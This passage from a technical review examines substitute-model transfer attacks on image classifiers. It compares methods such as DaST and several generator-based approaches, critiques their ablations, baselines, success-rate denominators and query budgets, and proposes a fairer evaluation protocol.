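Wang, Ge and colleagues, a different group, warn in their 2026 benchmark that inadequate baselines can lead to wrong conclusions about transfer attacks. That seems to have happened here. With a ResNet-18 substitute, the 2021 method's generated images achieved 49.28% in non-targeted attacks, below the 59.00% for Guo and colleagues' normally trained ResNet-18 on a similar target. In targeted attacks they achieved 33.20%, above Guo and colleagues' 25.34%. Sun and colleagues' results of 77.54% in non-targeted attacks and 41.21% in targeted ones are stronger evidence that generated data can compete with the target's own data, although their generator also learned from 4,000 real photographs.

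### What the target's answers contribute

Zhou and colleagues' normally trained baseline is easier to interpret, and it gives a less one-sided result.

| Test | Normally trained substitute | DaST, probabilities | DaST, top label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, non-targeted BIM | 85.70% | 96.36% | 64.61% |
| MNIST, non-targeted PGD | 37.93% | 53.99% | 23.22% |
| CIFAR-10, non-targeted BIM | 59.18% | 59.71% | 28.42% |
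| CIFAR-10, non-targeted PGD | 35.40% | 29.10% | 17.80% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted PGD | 10.46% | 14.09% | 8.32% |

With access to the target model's output probabilities, DaST did clearly better than the normal substitute on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the two were level under BIM, while under PGD the normal substitute did better in non-targeted attacks and DaST did better in targeted ones.

The normal substitute never used the target's answers, while DaST had millions of the target's probability lists, which also show how it ranks the wrong classes. When Zhou and colleagues limited DaST to top labels, it lost all five comparisons in the table, so its advantage may have come from the probabilities rather than the images. An attacker with the training set could get the same kind of information by submitting those images to the target, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

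As with BIM, the substitute's architecture had a large effect. DaST's success rate in non-targeted PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 ranged from 10.04% with a ResNet-18 to 56.14% with a VGG-13, a much wider gap than the 6 points between DaST and the normal substitute. Zhou and colleagues trained the normal CIFAR-10 substitute only as a ResNet-50, so it is unclear whether a VGG-13 trained on real images would have gained as much.

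### Equal numbers of labels

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, held these factors fixed. They trained three target models on CIFAR-10 and copied each with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, using only the targets' top labels. The query images came from CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 (real pictures in the same ten classes) or Stable Diffusion. The table shows how often the substitutes agreed with a ResNet-34 target on CIFAR-10 test images.

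| Labels from the target | CIFAR-10 images | CINIC-10 images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.50% | 71.49% | 66.32% |
| 10,000 | 91.01% | 84.69% | 73.40% |
| 45,000 | 93.40% | 89.64% | 77.28% |

Attacks transferred better from substitutes trained on 1,000 of the target's own images than from those trained on 45,000 generated ones. The order was the same for all three targets and all five query budgets, so with equal numbers of labels, images that resembled the target's clearly worked better.

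However, Oliynyk and colleagues measured only agreement, which does not determine gradient alignment, and did not attack the targets. They also used a fixed pool of generated images, whereas Wang and colleagues' generator adapts to the substitute during training. Oliynyk and colleagues' result makes it doubtful that generated images are inherently better, but does not rule out that they improve transfer.

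A decisive experiment would add attacks to this design. It would use one target and one substitute architecture, with separate substitutes trained on the target's own training images, other real images of the same classes, unrelated photographs and generated images. The target would label every image, and each substitute would get the same number of labels and training steps. If the budget exceeded 50,000 queries, crops and other variations of the real images could supply the rest.

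Researchers would then run one well-tuned attack from every substitute, over several training runs, and repeat the experiment with a second architecture. An extra substitute, trained on the target's images with the dataset's own labels, would show how much the images contribute and how much the target's answers do. Its success rate should be close to the published figures for ordinary transfer, so a much lower rate would reveal a weak baseline. If generated images still gave higher success rates than real ones at equal query counts, the case for resemblance would be much weaker. If they did so only with millions of queries, their advantage would come from quantity.

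### Keeping the classes apart

Oliynyk and colleagues' generated images were also too easy to classify. After only 1,000 queries to the ResNet-34, the substitute classified 94.58% of unseen generated images correctly, but only 66.06% of CIFAR-10 test images. It evidently learned little from additional clear images of each class. Sun and colleagues make much the same objection to generators that keep the classes apart, while Wang and colleagues consider separation one reason for their success.

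Wang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time to find out how much each contributed, starting with a simple generator that receives random noise and a class label. The table shows success rates with probability access against an AlexNet on MNIST and against the CIFAR-100 target.

| Parts included | MNIST, non-targeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-100, non-targeted | CIFAR-100, targeted |
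|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple generator | 29.42% | 26.29% | 8.27% | 3.27% |
| + class information in every block | 49.18% | 44.48% | 21.38% | 10.47% |
| + reconstruction of noise and class | 55.21% | 51.87% | 26.31% | 11.83% |
| + loss that separates the classes | 62.82% | 54.01% | 31.27% | 14.89% |
| + boundary examples | 66.31% | 59.29% | 35.48% | 17.23% |

The largest gain came from giving the generator the class at every stage, which makes it produce images of all the classes without requiring the classes to be far apart. This gain is better evidence for covering every class, which Sun and colleagues also want, than for separating the classes.

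The separation loss added 7.61 points in non-targeted attacks on MNIST, against 3.49 for boundary examples, but in targeted attacks the boundary examples added more (5.28 against 2.14). Averaged over both datasets, both goals and both kinds of access, separation added 3.7 points and boundary examples 3.4. The order of the steps also affects this comparison, because Wang and colleagues added the boundary examples last, when the substitute was already at its best, and never tested them without the separation loss. The ablation shows that separation helped their generator, but not that it helps more than closeness to the boundary, or that it would help a generator designed to work near the boundary.

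### Drawing the classes together

Sun and colleagues began with a generator trained only to make images that the substitute assigns to the intended class. They then added the discriminator with its proxy images, the similarity loss and the diversity loss. The table shows how often non-targeted attacks succeeded against a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Parts included | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, top label only | CIFAR-100, probabilities | CIFAR-100, top label only |
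|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 18.60% | 10.16% | 3.31% | 2.38% |
| + proxy images and discriminator | 28.59% | 24.73% | 27.40% | 20.28% |
| + diversity loss, no similarity loss | 49.70% | 46.26% | 42.84% | 41.38% |
| + similarity loss, no diversity loss | 50.92% | 50.20% | 45.67% | 44.65% |
| All parts | 77.54% | 75.00% | 64.08% | 61.16% |

The paper's comment that similarity was more useful than diversity is based on which loss gave the higher figure when used alone. On CIFAR-10 with probabilities, the difference is only 1.22 points. Similarity also led in the other three columns and in all four targeted tests, by 0.9 to 4.7 points. The lead is consistent but small, and all eight comparisons involve the same two targets.

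Using both losses raised success on CIFAR-10 from 50.92% with the better single loss to 77.54%, a much larger difference than that between the two losses. Separately, the losses added 21.1 and 22.3 points to the 28.59% achieved with proxy images. Together they added 49.0, slightly more than the sum. Sun and colleagues conclude that diversity can reach its potential only after the similarity loss has moved the images towards the boundary. However, the large gain from diversity alone suggests that the two losses contribute more evenly and that neither replaces the other.

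The ablation does not settle the dispute with Wang and colleagues, because none of its versions includes a loss that separates the classes. The diversity loss spreads the trucks among the boundaries with cars, ships and every other class, whereas Wang and colleagues' separation loss makes the substitute's outputs for trucks and cars less alike.

Comparing the two complete methods doesn't settle the question either, because Sun and colleagues also used a new generator and real images. On CIFAR-100 with probabilities, adding the proxy images and discriminator raised success by 24 points, more than either loss did alone. Every version with the similarity loss also had the proxy images, so it is unknown how well the loss works without them. In one analysis, Sun and colleagues gave DaST the same generator as their own method. DaST's success levelled off while its images were still relatively far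 from the boundary, and their method kept improving. However, DaST still lacked the proxy images and the diversity loss.

### How far the two aims conflict

Wang and colleagues' loss compares the substitute's outputs for images of different classes, while Sun and colleagues' loss compares the two highest class scores for a single image, so a batch can do fairly well on both.

Suppose the substitute gives an image intended as a truck a probability of 0.5 for "truck" and 0.5 for "car". If an image intended as a car gets the same two probabilities, the cosine similarity between the outputs is 1, where the separation loss is highest. If the car image is split between "car" and "ship" instead, the similarity falls to 0.5. If the second image is a bird split between "bird" and "frog", the similarity is 0. All of these images lie on a boundary between two classes, but the separation loss is lower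 when they lie on different boundaries.

Some conflict remains, because an image split between "truck" and "car" always overlaps with the car images in its batch. In a batch that contains every class, the separation loss reaches zero only if the substitute assigns each image to its own class with complete confidence. Sun and colleagues want to avoid that confidence. A weak separation loss might still help by keeping two classes from crowding around the boundary they share.

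Wang and colleagues avoid part of the conflict by separating the classes before making examples near the class boundaries. *SCME* (2023), a method for copying models with few queries, similarly trains a generator for variety both between and within classes, then blends the generated images with Mixup to get examples near the boundaries.

Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, combine the aims in a single generator. One loss resembles Sun and colleagues' similarity loss. Another rewards a high value of

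H(average over images of the probabilities for the other classes)

where H is the entropy. The averaging comes first, so each image can lie near a single boundary as long as the others in its class lie near different ones. Moraffah and Liu report higher success rates than earlier substitute methods, but they also changed the attack. Instead of following the substitute's gradients, they search the generator's possible outputs for the image of another class that is closest to the original. Their results show that the aims are compatible without showing how much each one contributes.

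Covering the boundary between every pair of classes gets harder as the number of classes grows. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so 50,000 queries would allow about 1,100 per pair. A hundred classes form 4,950 pairs, which leaves about ten queries for each. Sun and colleagues' training batches were limited in a similar way. On CIFAR-10, they generated 135 images of each class at a time, enough for 15 near each of the other nine classes. On CIFAR-100, they generated only ten per class, too few to put one near each of the other 99. Some pairs of classes may not share a boundary, but an attacker does not know which pairs to skip.

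An attacker with label-only access also has to balance the number of images per class. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* points out that the substitute learns under-represented classes poorly in this setting, so its method evens out the class counts. Balanced counts are compatible with either keeping classes apart or drawing them together, since the images of each class can lie anywhere relative to the boundary.

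To test separation properly, researchers would train four versions of one generator, using the separation loss, the similarity loss, both or neither. All four would have balanced classes and the diversity loss. The target, the substitute's architecture, the query budget and the final attack would stay the same, and any adversarial copies would count towards the budget. The researchers would first give all four versions the same proxy images, then repeat the test without any.

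The researchers would also need to measure how close the images were to the target's boundary, for example by searching along a path from each image until the target's label changed. Otherwise a generator could score well with images that were near the substitute's boundary but far from the target's. If adding separation to similarity lowered the success rate, Sun and colleagues would be right that keeping the classes apart is a mistake. If it raised the rate, the best images would be near the boundaries but spread among as many of them as possible.

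## Comparing methods in non-targeted and targeted attacks

The results of any test of training data also depend on how researchers score the attacks. Most papers on substitute training report separate success rates for non-targeted and targeted attacks, but they don't all calculate these rates the same way or give rival methods the same resources. Some of the resulting differences in success rate are as large as the gains the papers attribute to better data.

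### Why a chosen label is harder to reach

Suppose the target model gives an image scores of 3, 2.5 and 0 for classes A, B and C, so it predicts A. An attacker uses the substitute to craft a perturbation meant to make the target predict C. On the target, the perturbation adds 1 to B's score and 2 to C's. The scores are now 3, 3.5 and 2, so the target predicts B. The attack succeeds as a non-targeted attack but fails as a targeted one, even though C's score rose the most.

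If the effects grow in proportion to the size s of the perturbation, the scores become 3, 2.5 + s and 2s. B overtakes A once s passes 0.5, but C does not overtake B until s passes 2.5, so the targeted attack needs a perturbation five times as large. If the perturbation did not change B's score, C would have the highest score once s passed 1.5.

In general, let z_k be the target's score for class k, y the correct class and t the chosen one. Then

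non-targeted success: z_k > z_y for at least one class k other than y

targeted success: z_t > z_k for every class k other than t

With K classes, a non-targeted attack succeeds if any wrong class outscores the true class, while a targeted attack needs the chosen class to outscore all K − 1 others. For a targeted attack, the substitute must therefore reflect how the target model's scores for the wrong classes respond to a perturbation, which makes targeted attacks a stricter test of the substitute's training data. Consistent with this, Inkawhich and colleagues found that different training images nearly halved an ordinary attack's targeted success without lowering its non-targeted success.

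A perturbation that makes a model misclassify an image as class B succeeds as a non-targeted attack, but it succeeds as a targeted attack only if the attacker chose B. Some targeted attacks also succeed by chance. An image pushed into a random wrong class lands in the target class 1 time in 9 on CIFAR-10, but only 1 time in 999 on ImageNet.

### Targeted transfer since 2016

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave the first clear evidence that targeted attacks are harder to transfer than non-targeted ones. On large ImageNet classifiers, non-targeted examples transferred easily, but targeted examples made with the methods of the time almost never produced the chosen label on another model. A large proportion of targeted examples did transfer when each was crafted on several substitutes at once.

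Targeted attacks still succeed much less often than non-targeted ones. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues ran that ensemble method with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Its average success rate against four vision transformers outside the ensemble was 54.4% in non-targeted attacks and 0.6% in targeted ones. A newer ensemble method, MBA, which samples many versions of a fine-tuned substitute, averaged 71.0% and 40.7% against the same four models.

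L2T, an attack that transforms the image before each gradient calculation, achieved the highest targeted success rates from a single ResNet-50 substitute. It averaged 77.6% against seven other undefended networks. L2T equals or beats Everywhere Attack on all 13 models in Wang, Ge and colleagues' table, although they describe Everywhere Attack as the state of the art. Both attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time against an adversarially trained classifier.

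*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports much lower targeted success rates. Seven methods were tested with a ResNet-50 as the substitute. At 16/255, the best method averaged 71.9% in non-targeted attacks but 11.7% in targeted ones, and none of the other six exceeded 1.6% in the targeted setting. At 4/255, the best averages were 14.3% for non-targeted attacks and 0.3% for targeted ones. The number of steps may explain part of the disagreement, since these attacks took ten steps for either goal, whereas Wang, Ge and colleagues allowed 300 for targeted attacks.

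Targeted attacks succeed more often on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Several methods of training substitutes reach success rates of 30% to 40% there, and Shi and colleagues reported 66.87% in 2025 with access only to the target model's predicted labels.

### Which images count

Zhou and colleagues set out the protocol that most later papers on substitute training use. Non-targeted attacks start from images that the target model classifies correctly, and targeted attacks start from images that the model does not already classify as the chosen label. Excluded images do not count towards the success rate.

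Others use different denominators. The formula in the 2026 benchmark counts every image that the target gets wrong after the attack, including those it got wrong before. Shi and colleagues, in their mathematical argument but not in their experiments, count only the images on which the attack fooled the substitute.

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images, of which the target had classified 900 correctly. After the attack, it misclassifies 450 of the 900 and still misclassifies the other 100. Among the 900, the attack fooled the substitute on 600, including all 450 that fooled the target. The same attack then has three success rates:

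| Images counted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Target was correct before the attack | 450/900 = 50% |
| All images | 550/1,000 = 55% |
| Target was correct and the substitute was fooled | 450/600 = 75% |

Let a be the target's accuracy on clean images and r the success rate on the images it classified correctly. If its original errors remain errors, the rate over all images is

R = a·r + (1 − a)

An attack that does nothing scores 1 − a, so counting all images inflates the rate most for targets with low accuracy. The benchmark's rates for its adversarially trained classifier seem to be inflated in this way. FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM scored 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% against it, which suggests that it misclassifies about 39% of the clean images. If so, the formula reduces MI-FGSM's rate to 2.6%. It reduces the rate of DRA, a method that fine-tunes the substitute to improve its gradients, from 70.8%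 to 52%. DRA's rate would then be about 20 times MI-FGSM's, compared with 1.7 times before the correction.

The benchmark's averages also include the success rate on the substitute itself. Two targeted attacks, SU and IDAA, averaged 10.8% and 8.7%, but those figures include success rates of 100% and 34.3% on the ResNet-50 used to craft the examples. Excluding that model, SU averages 3.4% and IDAA 6.6%, so IDAA ranks higher.

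One row of the benchmark may mix targeted and non-targeted results. It lists targeted success rates of 36% to 49% for an attack called OPS against four defences, while every other attack in the table stays below 3% against them. The OPS figures resemble non-targeted rates.

A smaller flaw in Zhou and colleagues' protocol is that it uses different images for non-targeted and targeted attacks. A targeted attack can start from an image that the target model already misclassifies, as long as the wrong label is not the chosen one, and such images are often close to a decision boundary. In the example, suppose that 10 of the 100 misclassified images already have the chosen label and that none of the 1,000 images truly belongs to that class. If a targeted attack succeeds on 180 of the 900 correctly classified images and on 60 of the remaining 90, its success rate is 240/990, or 24.2%, compared with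 20% on the correctly classified images alone.

*Shared Vulnerabilities* avoids both problems by attacking only images that every model under comparison classifies correctly. This makes all the rates comparable, but it removes the harder images, and the set changes whenever researchers add a model.

### Rates that are hard to reconcile

Every targeted success on a correctly classified image is also a non-targeted success, so a targeted rate above the non-targeted one needs explaining. Wang and colleagues report 18 pairs of rates on MNIST for attackers who can see the target model's output probabilities, and the targeted rate is higher in five of them. The gap is largest for the substitute trained on the target model's own data, with a targeted rate of 40.27% and a non-targeted rate of 29.25%.

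The different denominators cannot explain that gap. If both attacks had fooled the same correctly classified images, the target would have had to misclassify at least 15.6% of the images before the attack, and the targeted attack would have had to succeed on all of those misclassified images. Networks rarely have such a high error rate on MNIST, and even the simple Azure tutorial model misclassified only about 8%.

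But the two rates come from separate attacks, and the non-targeted one may have stalled. The derivative of the loss with respect to the substitute's score for class k is p_k − 1 if k is the label in the loss and p_k otherwise. If the substitute gives the correct digit a probability that rounds to 1, all the derivatives in a non-targeted attack round to zero and the image hardly changes. A targeted attack uses the chosen label in the loss, so its derivative for that class is close to −1. All five reversals involve substitutes trained on real images, which may have been the most confident, but Wang and colleagues don't report confidence. Whatever the cause, the non-targeted rate understates what that substitute can achieve.

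In Shi and colleagues' label-only results on CIFAR-10, targeted and non-targeted attacks succeed at almost the same rate with BIM (70.72% and 70.79%). With PGD, the targeted rate is slightly higher (66.87% against 66.78%). Nearly every image that left its class must therefore have landed in the chosen one. For the other methods in the same BIM test, the targeted rate ranged from about 30% to 56% of the non-targeted rate, with DFME the highest. One possible explanation is that Shi and colleagues aimed at the most likely wrong class, like an attacker who aims at B in the three-class example, but they do not describe how they chose the target labels.

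With probability access, Shi and colleagues' method and DFME both have success rates exactly 1.00 point higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 in all six tests. Separate experiments on datasets with 10 and 100 classes should not differ by a constant, and the paper does not explain why these do. Until someone checks these figures, the CIFAR-100 results should not count as independent confirmation of the CIFAR-10 results.

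### Perturbations of different sizes

C&W perturbations vary in size between tests because the attack minimises them instead of using a fixed budget. In Zhou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a ResNet-50 substitute and probability access, C&W succeeded 13.52% of the time in non-targeted attacks and 26.53% in targeted ones. The targeted perturbations were 2.7 times as long (1.98 against 0.74), so the higher success rate does not mean that the targeted goal was easier.

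Perturbation length also affects Zhou and colleagues' comparison of architectures. The VGG-13 substitute reached 56.80% in non-targeted C&W attacks, with perturbations more than twice as long as the ResNet-50's. Length is only part of the explanation, since the ResNet-18's perturbations were as long as the VGG-13's and succeeded 11.54% of the time. On MNIST, they concluded that larger substitutes generally attack better. With FGSM, their largest network succeeded 69.76% of the time and their smallest 62.61%, but the largest network's perturbations were 24% longer. With BIM, where the lengths were nearly equal, the largest network led by only 1.5 points.

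Wang and colleagues give their perturbation budget as ε = 8, without a unit. For photographs, this would naturally mean 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, or about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. That is hard to believe for MNIST, where it would limit a perturbation's L2 length to 0.031 × √784, or about 0.88. Wang and colleagues report success rates above 60%, yet Zhou and colleagues' PGD perturbations on MNIST averaged 3.99 in length, and Papernot and colleagues used a pixel budget of 0.3. If ε were an L2 length instead, a CIFAR-10 perturbation could change pixel values by an average of 8/√3072, or about 0.14, which is easy to see. Wang and colleagues may have used different budgets for different datasets.

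The unit matters when Wang and colleagues compare their method with DaST on the Azure model. Their DaST figures are identical to the PGD results that Zhou and colleagues had published, which were for perturbations with average lengths between 3.88 and 4.46. The comparison is fair only if Wang and colleagues' own perturbations were about as long.

### How baselines change from paper to paper

A new method's reported advantage over older methods depends on how well its authors ran the older ones. The table gives the success rates that four papers report for DaST and Knockoff Nets in the same kind of test, a non-targeted PGD attack on CIFAR-10 with probability access.

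| Reported by | DaST | Knockoff Nets |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, VGG-13 substitute | 56.14% | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | 32.45% | 31.58% |
| Sun and colleagues | 32.45% | 22.04% |
| Shi and colleagues | 8.32% | 9.06% |

In the first three rows, a VGG-13 attacks a VGG-16, and the budgets were probably similar. Even so, DaST did 24 points worse when Wang and colleagues ran it than in its own paper. They may have used a more resistant VGG-16 or fewer queries, but the papers do not give enough detail to tell.

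The ranking depends on which DaST results are used. Wang and colleagues' method scored 42.31% in the non-targeted version of this test and 29.89% in the targeted version. Those scores are higher than DaST's in their own run, but lower than the 56.14% and 41.48% that Zhou and colleagues published for DaST. Sun and colleagues reused the lower DaST figures. Their method scored 41.21% in targeted attacks, 25 points above the reused figure but slightly below the published one. In non-targeted attacks, it scored 77.54%, above even the published 56.14%.

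Shi and colleagues may have obtained only 8.32% for DaST because of the substitute's architecture as well as their small budget of 150,000 queries per method. Their default substitute in other tests was a ResNet-18, with which Zhou and colleagues reached only 10.04%. If Shi and colleagues also used a ResNet-18 here, that could account for most of the difference.

Sun and colleagues ran their own test of Knockoff Nets with the same 4,000 photographs that their generator learned from. They did this for fairness, but it equalised the number of photographs, not the number of labels from the target. On CIFAR-10, their generator made 1,350 images at each step, and the target labelled all of them, so after three steps their substitute had more labels than the 4,000 photographs could supply. Knockoff Nets did 9.5 points better with whatever photographs Wang and colleagues used.

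Wang and colleagues' targeted result against an AlexNet on MNIST is 59.29% in two tables and 39.29% in a third. The discrepancy is probably a misprint, and it has also been copied between papers. The other three results that the tables share agree exactly, so a change of settings is unlikely. The higher figure is more plausible, because the lower one would mean that adding boundary examples cut this success rate by 15 points while raising the other seven in the ablation.

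Sun and colleagues quote the lower figure, which their own 61.05% beats by almost 22 points. It beats the higher figure, 59.29%, by less than 2 points. Their method was 0.65 points ahead on one of the other two MNIST targets and 7.35 points behind on the other, so it has no clear advantage in targeted attacks on MNIST with probability access.

### What counts as an equal query budget

Like Wang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues do not report a total number of queries. Giving every method the same total is fairer, but it can still favour one method. Shi and colleagues' limit of 150,000 queries suits a method that starts from recognisable pictures, and is far below the 2 million to 20 million that DaST needed to converge on the Azure model. The result shows which method works best for an attacker with that limit, but a different limit might give a different order. A graph of success against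 the number of queries would show where one method overtakes another.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions, recommend comparing either results at a fixed query budget or the queries needed for a fixed result. They also define the benefit of extra information as the difference between two attacks that are otherwise identical. For training data, the corresponding quantity is

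benefit of data D₁ over D₂ = success(D₁; M, O, Q) − success(D₂; M, O, Q)

where M stands for the models and attack algorithm, O for the kind of output the target returns and Q for the query budget. Many published comparisons change the generator, the proxy images and the number of queries at the same time, so they do not measure this difference.

Queries used to decide when to stop training are easy to overlook. DaST's published algorithm makes this decision by monitoring the substitute's accuracy and attack success. An attacker without real images cannot measure accuracy on them, and measuring attack success takes more queries to the target. The early stopping that Shi and colleagues recommend also requires these extra queries. A fair count would include them, unless researchers fix the stopping point in advance.

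The attacker's other resources also matter. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) classify attacks by how much the target reveals, whether the attacker can query it interactively, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. This helped them find stronger baselines. In one case, they improved a supposedly weaker attack by adding substitute models, and overturned the claims of a paper whose method had beaten it. By this standard, a method that starts with nothing is not directly comparable with one that starts with 4,000 photographs, or one that starts with class names and a trained diffusion model. Researchers can still compare such methods but should give each the other's resources where possible.

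### A recommended protocol

A fair comparison would use the same correctly classified images for non-targeted and targeted attacks and for every target model. It would also state how the attacker chooses the labels for targeted attacks. Random wrong labels are a reasonable default, because choosing the model's second most likely class makes the two kinds of attack nearly the same. The comparison would also report each target model's accuracy on clean images, so that readers can convert success rates that use other denominators.

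They would also report how often a white-box attack succeeds on each target. *Shared Vulnerabilities* divides the transfer rate by this figure, much as gradient alignment measures the fraction of the white-box effect that survives. In one of its tests, PGD examples from a robust Swin-B fooled a robust ViT-B 13.6% of the time and a robust ConvNeXt-B 2.2% of the time. The white-box rates were 42.0% and 14.2%, so the transfer rate was about 32% of the white-box rate for ViT-B and 15% for ConvNeXt-B. Dividing by the white-box rate reduces the difference between the two targets from about sixfold to twofold.

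It is better to compare attack methods at two perturbation budgets than at one. *Shared Vulnerabilities* argues that at 16/255 a perturbation can fool many models just by degrading the picture, and uses 4/255 as its main setting. As evidence, it reports that at 16/255, PGD examples from a robust Swin-B fooled four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time, while those from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other networks 6.2% of the time on average. But both sets of examples had the same budget, so distortion of that size is not enough by itself. Testing random noise of the same size, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013, would measure how much distortion contributes.

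Wang, Ge and colleagues advise researchers to save adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, because rounding the pixel values can weaken a perturbation. They also recommend reporting how much computation an attack uses, since many recent attacks succeed more often by calculating far more gradients per image.

Testing several substitute architectures is essential because the best one depends on how the attacker generates the data. Against a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' method did best with a ResNet-18 substitute (49.28%), while DaST did worst with that architecture. By each paper's own figures, DaST scored 14 points higher than the other method with a VGG-13 substitute and 39 points lower with a ResNet-18.

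Finally, researchers should repeat the whole process, including the training of the generator and the substitute, and report the spread of the results. Wang and colleagues average five runs and Shi and colleagues three, but neither group reports the spread. Sun and colleagues drop the best and worst of five runs and average the other three, which can hide a failure that matters to an attacker who can make only one run. For example, if five runs gave 30%, 70%, 75%, 76% and 78%, this method would give 73.7%, whereas the average of all five is 65.8%.

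The number of test images sets a limit on precision as well. For a success rate r measured on m images, the 95% margin of error is roughly

±1.96 √(r(1 − r)/m)

At an attack success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of test images is 1 point with 10,000 images and 4.4 points with the 500 used in *Shared Vulnerabilities*. Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty. The 1.22-point lead of Sun and colleagues' similarity loss over their diversity loss is therefore too small to interpret without knowing how much their runs varied.
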